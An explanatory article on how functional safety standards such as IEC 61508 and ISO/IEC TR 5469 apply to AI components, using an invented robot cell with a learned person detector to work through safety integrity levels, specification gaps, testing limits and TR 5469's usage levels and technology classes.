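# Safe decisions from AI components in software: the central problem of AI safety standards

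## Functional safety and learned components: the background

The central question in the AI standards work of Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is how a machine can provide "a certain functionality safely" when artificial intelligence makes some of its decisions. For ordinary software, engineers have had an agreed answer since the late 1990s. It comes from functional safety, the discipline that deals with protective systems, such as the barriers at a level crossing, the switch that cuts the power to a saw when someone lifts the guard, and the computers that now do much of this work. This answer assumes that people wrote the software to a specification, which is not the case for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

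The words "a certain functionality" narrow the problem considerably. An engineer working to a safety standard has to show that one function of one machine, under stated conditions, will protect people from a particular kind of harm, not that AI is safe in general.

### Harm, risk and the safe state

Take a robot that lifts castings inside a fenced cell. About twice an hour a worker goes in to clear a jam. The arm can kill, so it must stop whenever someone is inside, and a camera with a learned person detector triggers the stop. (The cell and its numbers are invented, to have one plain case throughout.)

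The terms used to describe the cell come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general functional safety standard. A later document on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the definitions, and its text is freely available in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving arm. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, here the worker stepping within reach while the arm is still moving. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

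By that definition a safe cell still carries some risk, and someone has to decide how much. The older wording of IEC 61508, reproduced in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, bases tolerable risk on "the current values of society", while TR 5469 bases it on the current state of the art. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objected that the older definition does not specify who has to accept the risk. By his figures, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, and people kept driving, so on a literal reading the roads were safe. The objection is fair, but engineering cannot start until somebody sets a level, and Ladkin accepts that the level comes from society rather than from theory.

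A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. A safe state is one in which the hazard poses no intolerable risk. In this cell, the safe state is the arm at standstill. The function runs from the camera through the detector and the switching logic to the brakes.

The reference to a specific event matters because the same condition can be safe against one event and dangerous in another. Jet engines have thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing. Keeping them shut is safe in flight but can be dangerous on a wet runway, and Ladkin recounts two accidents that show this. In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a reverser deployed in flight, despite an interlock designed to prevent it. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed fast on a very wet runway in Warsaw. The logic that keeps reversers and wing spoilers shut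 in the air kept them shut for about nine seconds on the ground, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. For robots, stopping is usually safe, but it doesn't help a worker whose hand is already in the gripper. Some protective devices fit the definition badly. An airbag makes injuries milder but doesn't reduce the damage to the car, so Ladkin would admit it as an "honorary safety function".

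Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such protective systems working correctly. In Ladkin's example of a level crossing, it covers whether the barriers come down when a train approaches, but not whether their paint contains lead. Good practice under IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first (a robot too weak to hurt anyone), then guards and protective devices, and last, information for users, such as a sign on the gate. TR 5469 deals with AI only in the second step.

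### Safe, accurate, reliable, secure

Accuracy, the share of cases the detector gets right, can be badly misleading. In a quieter cell, somebody might be present for 86 seconds a day, a thousandth of the time. A detector that answers "empty" for every image would be right 99.9% of the time and never stop the robot. A more sensible detector might catch 999 of every 1,000 people who enter. In the busy cell, with two entries an hour around the clock, it would miss someone about every three weeks.

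Suppose instead that a detector mistakes shadows and hanging cables for people and needlessly stops the robot thirty times a shift, but never overlooks a person. The detector is inaccurate, but its errors are what IEC 61508 calls safe failures. The standard's definition, as quoted in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, includes failures that trigger the safety function needlessly and so put the equipment into a safe state. These stops reduce production, and sometimes they also create a hazard, because workers who lose patience with a guard that trips all day may find a way to switch it off. The risk assessment has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and switching off the guard is foreseeable misuse.

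Reliability is the probability that something does its specified job for a stated time. A robot that lifts castings for ten years without a fault is reliable, but it is unsafe if it would hit a person who walked in. For the robot's stop function alone, safety is a matter of reliability. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a protective system performs its safety functions satisfactorily, under stated conditions, over a stated period.

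Security means protection against people who intend to interfere. A detector can be secure and still miss a worker. But anyone who can tamper with the camera's images can keep the robot running when it should stop, so poor security can make the robot unsafe. According to BSI, the British standards body, a coming specification on AI and functional safety includes security threats in its scope.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

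A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, often many millions of them. The detector's formula takes the pixel values of an image and yields a score between 0 and 1 for "person present". Before training, the weights are random and the scores are useless. Training needs a large collection of images that people have labelled "person" or "no person". The training program runs an image through the formula and measures the gap between score and label with a loss function L. For each weight w, it computes the derivative ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss changes with w. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. It repeats this over the whole collection many times, usually until the scores on images held back from training stop improving. The developers then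 freeze the weights and install the formula in the cell, where it scores each image, and the robot stops if the score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. Nothing that happens in the cell changes the weights, but the developers can still move the threshold. Lowering it to 0.2 means fewer overlooked people and more needless stops.

No line of this formula describes a person, which is why the Bureau of Indian Standards text separates the model from its parameters. The code that executes the formula is ordinary software, and existing methods cover it. The detector's learned information about people is in the weights, which in a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify. The British engineering institution IET's guide *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) adds that flaws in the data carry over into the learned algorithm. If the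 training images showed only standing workers, the detector may well fail to detect one who is kneeling.

Some AI systems keep learning while in use. TR 5469 assigns usage levels according to how directly AI affects a safety function, and its classification table allows learning during use only where the AI has no influence on that function.

### Random and systematic failure

Random hardware failures occur when parts wear out or break, such as when a camera cable breaks or a memory chip loses a bit. Nobody can predict when a given part will fail, but records from many identical parts give a fair estimate of the failure rate. The usual remedy is a second channel, because two cables seldom break at the same time.

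A systematic failure has a fixed cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation removes it. If a programmer confuses millimetres with centimetres in the stopping distance, every copy of the program contains the mistake, and a backup computer running the same program will make it at the same moment. The definitions in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary, show that all software bugs are of this kind. The fault is there from the start, and the failure occurs when certain input data activate it.

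The line between random and systematic failure is not always clear. Tests after the Lauda Air crash showed that rubber seals in the interlock became brittle with age and that the fragments could jam a valve. Ageing is typical of random failure, but every interlock with such seals had the same weakness, and replacing parts with identical ones would not have removed it.

Missing a worker is also a systematic failure. With frozen weights, the detector ordinarily gives the same score for the same image. If it misses a man kneeling in grey overalls today, it will miss him tomorrow in the same pose and light, and so will a second copy given the same image. The misses look random because the scenes vary. TR 5469 describes models whose output seems probabilistic although the models are often deterministic. A figure such as one missed entry in a thousand therefore holds only for the mix of people,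 poses and lighting it was measured on.

When protective systems were purely hardware, functional safety dealt mainly with random failures. As these systems came to rely on software, the emphasis moved to systematic failures, and engineers now know a great deal about avoiding them in conventional programs.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands for functions in frequent or continuous use are as follows, with each upper limit converted into years of uninterrupted operation.

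| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than one in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

A dangerous failure is one that can leave the protective system in a hazardous state or unable to do its job, so needless stops do not count. The required level follows from the gap between the risk without protection and the tolerable risk. Suppose the factory accepts at most one serious injury in ten million hours. Somebody walks in every half hour, so if the stop function failed silently, someone would walk in unprotected within half an hour. The engineers therefore conservatively treat every such failure as an injury, which means the function must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. This is SIL 3. The detector that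 overlooks one entry in a thousand does so every 500 hours, which is 20,000 times the SIL 3 limit and 200 times even the SIL 1 limit.

That comparison only indicates the scale. The figures apply to random hardware failures, as the software company itemis explains in its glossary. Systematic faults do not have a meaningful probability in this scheme, so IEC 61508 addresses them with requirements on the development process that get stricter as the level rises.

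Ladkin doubts that the coupling works. Careful methods may well give better software, but nobody had shown that a given technique produces a given level of quality. He also reports two complaints from other engineers. Martyn Thomas noted that a function allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours falls below SIL 1 and gets no guidance, although even that rate is hard to achieve in some cases. Derek Fowler considered air traffic control, which has about a hundred independent subsystems whose failure rates add up. If each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lowest anyone may claim under the standard, the total is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is SIL 2. A SIL applies to a single safety function and should not be read as a grade for the whole installation.

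Carmakers use a different scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the lowest, to D. Engineers assign each hazard a level based on how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver or others could still avert it. Steering that locks at motorway speed is rated D. Hazards that rank below A need only ordinary quality management.

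### The documents and their force

Six documents make up most of the field, and sections of the later ones lean heavily on the earlier.

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable protective systems.
- ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles and contains the ASIL scheme.
- ISO 21448, also for road vehicles, covers functional insufficiencies: shortfalls in what a system was meant or able to do, which can cause harm although nothing has broken.
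- ISO/IEC TR 5469 surveys the properties, risks and methods that matter when AI is used in or around safety functions.
- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles; a draft from ISO includes a chapter on applying ISO 26262 to the development of AI systems.
- ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in preparation, covers the ground of TR 5469 again, this time with requirements, which DIN, the German standards body, describes as a companion to the existing functional safety standards.

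The letters in the titles show how much authority each document has. An international standard contains requirements that national members have approved by vote after an enquiry. A technical specification (TS) also contains requirements, but a committee issues it while the subject is still developing or when full agreement cannot be reached. A publicly available specification (PAS) meets an urgent need on a narrower consensus, and after a few years the committee has to convert or withdraw it. A technical report (TR) gives information but contains no requirements to comply with.

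Even a full standard is not a law. All IEC publications "have the form of recommendations", according to the foreword to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the definitions for the third edition of IEC 61508. But authorities can still give them weight. Ladkin reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which English law requires.

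When TR 5469 appeared in 2024, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some expressly forbade it. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) likewise concluded in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the assurance that safety-critical AI requires was not yet in place. The third edition of IEC 61508, now in draft, adds definitions for AI, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. TS 22440 is less far along. Its third part, a set of worked examples (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*), was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

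## Why the usual argument for safe software fails for a learned component

The existing software standards rely on an argument whose premises hold for written programs but mostly fail for trained networks. To follow the argument in a simpler case, suppose the robot cell has no AI, and a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the gate, replaces the camera. The gate is 2 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, and a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in 1.25 seconds. The arm needs 0.9 seconds to brake. That leaves 0.35 seconds for everything else, and the engineers give 0.1 seconds of it to the software. When anything interrupts a beam, the program must send the stop command within 0.1 seconds and keep sending it until someone presses the reset button outside the fence.

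### The 4+1 principles

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) examines the software standards for aircraft, railways, cars and general industry and finds that they share a few ideas despite using very different terminology. It states four principles and a fifth that applies across the other four, hence the name "4+1".

Safety requirements for software have to address how it could contribute to particular hazards, because a general demand for correct software is too vague. Some infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, suffered from "key bounce", in which the software registered one keystroke as several. A nurse who entered 10 millilitres per hour could set the pump to 100. An engineer who starts from the overdose will check the keypad sooner than one who has only been told to avoid bugs.

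Engineers must then preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down into details. In the cell, the intent is that the arm is still before anyone can reach it, and the detail is the figure of 0.1 seconds. But the engineers calculated that figure for a walking worker. A worker running at 3 metres per second reaches the arm after 0.67 seconds, while it is still moving, even though the software has met its requirement.

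The third principle is that the software satisfies its requirements, which developers show by review, testing and sometimes mathematical proof. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because a software error shut down its descent engines too early. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the tests had not adequately covered brief false signals from the touchdown sensors.

Software that satisfies every requirement can still do something hazardous that nobody specified, so developers have to find and deal with such behaviour. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its pilots false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had correctly switched to a backup. But a restart erased the record of the failure, and when the backup failed too, the software went back to the broken accelerometer. The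 light curtain program could fail in a similar way. If a power cut erases the stop command, the robot may start again with the worker still inside. Developers can prevent this with one line of code that makes the program start in the stopped state.

The principle that applies to all the others is that confidence in meeting them should be proportionate to the software's share of the risk. The Boeing 777's primary flight computers had no fallback that could prevent a loss of control, so their developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so the software needed less evidence.

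The whole argument for the light curtain might concern thirty lines of code. A reviewer can read them in an afternoon, find the line that implements each requirement and check that no other line cancels the stop command. The reviewer can't do this for the learned detector, because it has no lines of code that implement individual requirements.

### No specification to trace

When developers train a network, their choice of images and loss function takes the place of a specification. Clause 9.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, lists this first among the problems of verification, because there are no individual statements to trace each behaviour back to. Developers can write "detect every person", but that leaves many cases undecided. TR 5469 gives the example of a pedestrian detector and a person in a wheelchair. In the cell, somebody would have to decide whether "person"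 covers an arm that reaches through the fence, or a worker visible only from the knees down behind a pallet.

In *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) use "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. They trace it to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A human attendant at the gate would stop the robot for a visitor's child even without a rule about children.

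Ordinary software can also have an incomplete specification, as the Warsaw accident described earlier shows. In the simplified account of Hawkins and colleagues, the A320's software released the wing spoilers only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it allowed the reversers only if the weight condition was met. The crew had banked the aircraft against a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind, so it came down on one side, and the wheel on the ground slid over the water without spinning up. While neither condition was met, the software blocked both the spoilers and the reversers, as specified.

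This reply refutes the claim that conventional software has a complete specification. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, say that current certification requires a correct and complete specification before operation, but the Warsaw accident shows that a certified aircraft can lack one. Still, a fault in conventional software can be traced to a condition that someone can change. Anyone investigating the A320 could find the two conditions, see why they failed on a wet runway and propose different ones. If the detector overlooks a kneeling worker, its developers have no such condition to correct, though they can add images and train it again. Rueß and Burton also note that designers turn to AI mainly where nobody can know the full details of the surroundings in advance, so the gaps in the specification will tend to be larger than in a landing-gear program.

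### Functional insufficiency

A worker can be harmed in this way even if no part of the cell has broken. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality". Burton and McDermid report that the standard defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality or its implementation. The insufficiency may therefore lie in the specification or the performance.

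Suppose the cell's engineers specify that the detector must find anyone whose head is at least 1.2 metres above the floor. A worker kneels at the jammed gripper with his head at 0.9 metres. The detector misses him but still meets its specification, so the fault is an insufficiency of specification. A performance insufficiency can remain even if the engineers include kneeling workers in the specification and the training images. The detector might give a man kneeling in grey overalls on a grey floor at dusk a score of only 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, and the robot would keep moving.

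The distinction helps engineers decide where to look for a remedy, although it isn't always clear with a learned component. If the written specification mentions kneeling workers but the training images contain none, one engineer may blame the data as an incomplete specification and another may blame the detector for poor performance. Both views are reasonable, because the images help specify what the detector should recognise.

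In ISO 21448, triggering conditions are the circumstances that expose an insufficiency. Here they are the posture, the overalls and the dusk together. Such combinations are hard to foresee. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved a white truck, its height, its angle to the car and a brightly lit sky. Under ISO 21448, developers search for triggering conditions, change the design or restrict the conditions of use, and then argue that any triggering conditions they have not found are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid object that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "sufficiently", and they expect unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex system of this kind. They use the term "assurance uncertainty" for the resulting doubt about whether the safety argument is complete and valid.

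### Behaviour that nobody can read in the code

A reviewer can check the code that runs the detector and find no faults, but the code would look the same if the network had learned to recognise forklifts instead of people. The reviewer could also check the network's ten million weights, but at one weight per second for eight hours a day, this would take 347 working days and still not show what the network does with a kneeling man.

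Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that engineers consider this infeasible for machine learning. Hazard analysis is also harder for a learned component. In the Boeing case, someone who studied the restart logic could have asked what happens to the record of a failed accelerometer. For AI, the consultancy Adelard concludes in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, that opaque decision-making and missing specifications together make hazard analysis very difficult. If a network keeps learning in operation, its developers would also have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

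The developers also cannot correct one behaviour and leave the others alone. In conventional safety software, each hazard usually has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test separately. TR 5469 notes that training data added to counter one risk may affect the countermeasures for others. A toy detector with two weights shows how this can happen.

Let the score be s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ measures how upright an object is and x₂ how much it moves, both between 0 and 1. The weights are w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = 0.4, and the robot stops if s exceeds 0.5. A swinging cable with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5 scores 0.68, so the robot stops needlessly. A worker standing still, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, scores 0.58, so the robot rightly stops.

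The developers want fewer needless stops, so they train on the cable with the label y = 0. With the loss L = ½(s − y)², the derivative for each weight is (s − y) times its input x, which gives 0.544 for w₁ and 0.34 for w₂. A step with η = 0.5 changes the weights to 0.328 and 0.23. The cable now scores 0.38 and no longer stops the robot, but the worker's score has also dropped, to 0.32, so the detector misses him.

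Real training would also show the network its worker images again, and a large network has more ways to separate workers from cables. But the developers still can't tell from the new images which other scores have changed, so they have to repeat the tests for every hazard, including those whose scores they did not mean to change.

### Small models and explanations

One objection is that a person can review the toy detector completely. A reviewer who added up its new weights would get 0.558 and notice that even an object with the maximum value for every feature barely clears the threshold. TR 5469 allows for this possibility. Engineers can often set the parameters of simple linear functions or logical rules by hand, and can sometimes analyse and verify parameters that a learning algorithm has produced. Such models may then go through the existing standards, which puts them in the most favourable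 of TR 5469's technology classes.

The objection is right for components that use a few meaningful measurements, especially where science already explains how these measurements determine the result. A learned rule that shuts down a pump based on temperature and pressure might be one such component. But TR 5469 warns that even decision trees, which are supposedly readable, soon become too complex to understand in real applications. A tree with three yes-or-no questions in each series has at most eight outcomes, while a tree with twenty can have more than a million. TR 5469 also mentions methods that compress decision trees so that experts can review them again.

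For the camera, a small model mostly moves the difficulty to computing "upright" from the pixels. If a large network does this, the reviewer can read the two final weights but not the part that decides whether a kneeling man counts as upright.

Engineers can also keep the large network and explain its decisions. A heat map, for instance, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the score. Some methods work without access to the network's interior. They hide random parts of the image, record how the score changes and estimate from many trials which regions mattered. If the map for a detected worker highlights only his yellow helmet, the detector may have learned to find helmets, and a worker who has taken his off could be in danger. Explanations can also help investigators after an accident if the system recorded the images.

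However, this is not an adequate replacement for code review. A heat map covers only one image, whereas the line of code that stops the robot applies to every interruption of a beam. An explanation may also be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. TR 5469 adds that explaining a network's middle layers is not enough to justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the claim.

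TR 5469 says that if engineers had a sufficiently complete explanation of a network, they could assure it much as they assure conventional software, or extract what it has learned and write that as an ordinary program. But it also says that demanding such an explanation for every system that existing standards cover only in part is impractical at present. Indirect evidence about the data, the training process and the tests is more readily available. Engineers should use explanation methods because they are good at finding particular faults, but these methods have not restored the reviewer's ability to say that a fault is absent.

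### Tests that cover the code and little else

Test coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has exercised. It is informative for the light curtain because the program's structure follows the problem's. The beam is either free or interrupted, and the code has a branch for each case, so two tests can execute both branches. If the test passes for the third beam, and the reviewer sees that the same line of code handles the fourth, the reviewer has good reason to expect the same result.

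A network largely lacks this correspondence, and TR 5469 concludes that many established test techniques become inefficient or entirely ineffective. A single photograph of an empty cell runs practically every line of code that processes a photograph of a worker, so coverage can reach 100% before anyone has tested the detector on a person.

Counting the network's internal states instead does not fix the measure. Many networks are made of units that pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so each unit acts as a switch. A thousand units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of switch positions, or about 10³⁰¹. Most of these probably never occur, but no test programme could cover the rest, and reaching a combination would not show that the detector's answer was right.

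A detector with frozen weights is hard to test because a pass on one image is weak evidence about images very close to it. Rueß and Burton refer to attacks that fool a deep network by changing one pixel. They attribute the loss of testability to non-determinism, but that explanation doesn't fit such a detector well, since the same image ordinarily gets the same score. Large test samples can still show roughly how often the detector fails under similar conditions.

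The usual argument can also fail for hand-written software, because some programs are too hard to test. Rueß and Burton describe a 2011 NASA study of a program that controlled vehicle acceleration. Several parts of the program could read the sensors at unpredictable times relative to one another, so the results could depend on timing. The investigators called the software "untestable". But the developers of that program could have chosen a simpler design, with fixed timing and fewer parts running at once. The developers of the camera detector have no comparably simple program to use instead, which is why they trained a network.

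### Errors that remain after release

If a tester finds one case in which an interrupted beam doesn't stop the robot, the developers must fix the bug before release. A detector, however, normally goes into service with known errors. Its developers may have tested it on 10,000 entries and found ten misses. They can retrain it until it passes on those ten images, but the new version may miss others, and its score on the old ten is no longer good evidence of how it will perform on new images. TR 5469 states that a network cannot learn what is missing from the data and learns what is there only imperfectly. Rueß and Burton add that a network may even give wrong answers for images it was trained on.

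Conventional software contains errors too, sometimes deadly ones. Hawkins and colleagues describe a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept a Scud during the first Gulf War, partly because its software lost precision in converting a number. The Scud killed 28 soldiers and injured 98. But a developer who had known about the error would have had a specific fault to correct. For the detector, the claim that the software satisfies its requirement has to become a claim that it does so often enough, and somebody must specify how often that is and what protects the worker in the remaining cases.

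Confidence in proportion to risk is then harder to obtain. IEC 61508 requires a stricter process at higher levels, on the assumption that more careful work leaves fewer faults in the program. Careful work also improves a detector, but the one in the robot cell falls short of SIL 3 by a factor of 20,000.

### Which techniques still apply

The old standards still have some use for a system with a network in it. Annex A of TR 5469 discusses what each technique in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, can do for AI. A selection of these techniques gives the general picture.

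| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Use with AI, according to TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Coding standards, structured programming | Suitable for supporting code; very difficult for the trained model |
| Tracing system requirements to software requirements | Normal for supporting code; sometimes difficult for the model, whose requirements are hard to define |
| Formal proof | Possible for some parts, hardly for the whole |
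| Functional and black-box testing | Applicable |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Software that keeps no internal state | Not appropriate |

Most methods that depend on the model's inner structure do not carry over, unlike those that treat it as a closed box. One or two of the annex's verdicts look too sweeping. For example, it is hard to see why a stateless design should be inappropriate for a frozen detector that scores each image separately and keeps no memory between images. The annex also calls tracing from requirements to software architecture applicable, although clause 9.2 describes traceability as a problem. Both can be true if an engineer can trace the requirement "detect people" to the network as a whole but not to any part inside it.

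The table of architecture techniques in IEC 61508-3 also has an entry on AI, headed "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The heading refers to AI that corrects faults, so the entry covers a narrower use than a detector that decides whether the robot stops. TR 5469 doesn't interpret the entry and says only that it is under review for future editions, in line with the work of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. The entry on dynamic reconfiguration, which is relevant to robots that adjust their own weights as they learn, is also under review.

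Rueß and Burton concluded in 2022 that neither ISO 26262 nor the aviation software standard DO-178C could readily be applied to AI systems, and referred to a 2018 discussion by Salay and Czarnecki of the limits of prescriptive standards. They describe one alternative, three "Overarching Properties" that Holloway proposed in 2018. These are that the system does what it is supposed to do under foreseeable conditions, that its developers have properly specified what that is, and that it causes no unacceptable harm. An assessor would judge the evidence for these properties instead of checking off a prescribed list of techniques.

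Rueß and Burton saw no large-scale use of the approach in certification at the time. Work on it has continued in aviation, where the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies it to a learned system at level A, the most demanding design assurance level. The approach does not require developers to produce coverage figures that mean little for a network, but they still have to state what the system is supposed to do. In the robot cell, that includes deciding which people the detector must find, in which postures, and with how much of the body in view.

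## Where the AI sits in the system: usage levels and technology classes

In the robot cell, one network could decide when the arm stops, another could check the camera lens for dirt, and a third could plan the order in which the arm lifts castings. A language model could have written the stop program before the cell opened. An error in the lens check endangers the worker less directly than an error in the detector, so the engineers need different evidence for each. Clause 6.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, classifies AI by usage level, which is how directly it affects a safety function, and by technology class, which is how far known methods can show that it is safe. The clause presents this scheme as an example, so companies can adapt it.

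### The two axes

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The detector that stops the arm |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that checks the lens and alerts maintenance |
| B1 | Only in the development of a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the stop program |
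| B2 | Only in development, where no automated decision is possible | An AI tool that helps program a display showing whether the gate is open |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A planner whose choices change how often workers go in |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A speed optimiser on a separate computer, behind a fixed speed limit |

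In Class I, engineers can develop and review the component with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the task, but engineers can find additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, neither the existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough. A simple learned rule whose parameters an engineer has checked can be Class I. A neural network usually falls into two classes, because the libraries that run it are ordinary Class I code, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

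A component's class can change without any change to the component. TR 5469 describes Class III as of its publication in January 2024, so a network could move to Class II if someone has since invented a way to test it. The words "necessary risk reduction" also suggest that the class depends on how much protection the factory needs. If engineers can show that a detector misses fewer than one person in a hundred, but not that it misses fewer than one in a million, the detector would be Class II for a modest requirement and Class III for a strict one. TR 5469 doesn't say this explicitly, and its table has no column for safety integrity levels.

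The six levels and three classes give 18 combinations, but the table has only three outcomes. Engineers apply the risk reduction concepts of the existing standards to Class I components at every level, and to components of all classes at level D. Class II components at levels A1 to C need an "appropriate set of requirements", which, according to a footnote, engineers arrive at by combining the existing concepts with the later clauses on properties, testing, architecture and process. For Class III components at levels A1 to C, no suitable set of properties and methods was known.

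A Class II detector that stops the arm therefore gets the same entry as a Class II planner outside the safety function. Their requirements should differ, but TR 5469 has no separate list for each level. A dispute over whether a use is A1 or A2 mostly affects how much evidence an assessor expects, while one over C or D can decide whether the factory may use an unverifiable network at all.

The remaining footnotes restrict the AI to offline learning, during development, at every level except D. Clause 8.2 only advises very careful consideration before using a self-changing system at levels A to C. If an engineer cited the clause to justify a level C planner that keeps learning in use, an assessor could cite the footnotes against it. The footnotes are the safer guide, because a planner that keeps learning can change after it is tested, so the test results are weak evidence of how it will behave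 later.

### Classifying the components of the cell

The detector is part of the running safety function, and no person reviews its score before the brakes are applied, so its usage level is A1. The existing standards can't cover its trained weights, which rules out Class I. It is Class II if its developers can name suitable methods for every property that matters, and Class III if they can't. In either case, the table requires frozen weights.

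Suppose the detector only sounded an alarm, and an operator pressed the stop button. Nominally, the AI would no longer decide anything, and the level would drop to A2. But an operator who has heard thirty false alarms in a shift may ignore the next one. An operator who trusts the detector may stop watching the gate, and then nobody will press the button if the detector misses someone. TR 5469 acknowledges that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In its example, a driver who doesn't know about black ice doesn't understand why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

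**A network that checks the lens** for dirt and reports to maintenance is A2, since TR 5469 gives diagnosis as its example of that level, though according to a note the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis. Suppose dirt blinds the detector once in 1,000 hours and the network misses one case in ten. If nothing else checks the lens, the robot runs with a blind detector once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often as the SIL 3 limit allows for dangerous failures. An assessor should then examine the network about as strictly as the detector. The cell could also have a conventional test that stops the arm whenever the camera image no longer shows a striped target on the far wall. If that test is good enough on its own, the network is only extra protection, and its developers could argue for level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure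 isn't critical.

**A language model that writes the stop program** never runs in the cell. It is at level B1 because it helps develop a function that decides automatically when to stop the arm. The wording is less clear about a tool that only suggests test cases for the same program. Under a literal reading, the tool is also at B1, because the function still decides automatically. A reader who takes B1 and B2 as a measure of the AI's influence would choose B2, because an engineer has written every line of the program.

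The technology class is harder to settle. Nobody can review a large language model weight by weight, so a strict assessor could put it in Class III, which has no route at B1 in the table. The factory then couldn't use thirty lines of generated code even if an engineer had checked every one. It makes more sense to classify the program that stays in the cell. That program is ordinary software, and a reviewer who can check a hand-written light curtain program can check a generated one too.

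That reasoning gets weaker as the program grows, since at thirty lines an afternoon, 30,000 lines take a thousand afternoons. It also gets weaker if the same model writes the tests. For example, the stop command has to last until someone presses the reset button outside the fence. If the model interprets this as "until the beam is free again", the program may restart the arm with the worker inside, and the tests may still pass.

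The standards so far give little help with generated code. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), published as PAS 8800, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. The planned TS 22440 will cover these tools. TR 5469 covers AI that helps to design and develop safety functions. The scope of Part 1 of TS 22440, on which DIN opened a German project in February 2025, adds AI that helps to verify them, so the specification would apply to AI-written test suites as well as AI-written programs. The scope does not specify how much evidence either would need, and the part with the requirements was still unpublished in 2026. For now, an assessor can at least hold the generated program to the ordinary software requirements of IEC 61508-3.

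**A planner that sets the order of the castings** can affect safety without changing the stop function. If its sequence jams three times as often, workers go in six times an hour instead of twice. The detector then misses a worker every 167 hours instead of every 500, although it works as well as before. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C.

The usage level becomes doubtful if the factory relies on the planner for safety. Suppose the planner reduces jams to one every two hours, and the engineers use that figure to justify a less dependable stop function. A planner failure could then raise the risk above what is tolerable, so an assessor could reasonably count the planner as part of the protection and demand A1. The engineers can avoid this dispute by basing their calculation on the highest jam rate the planner could cause.

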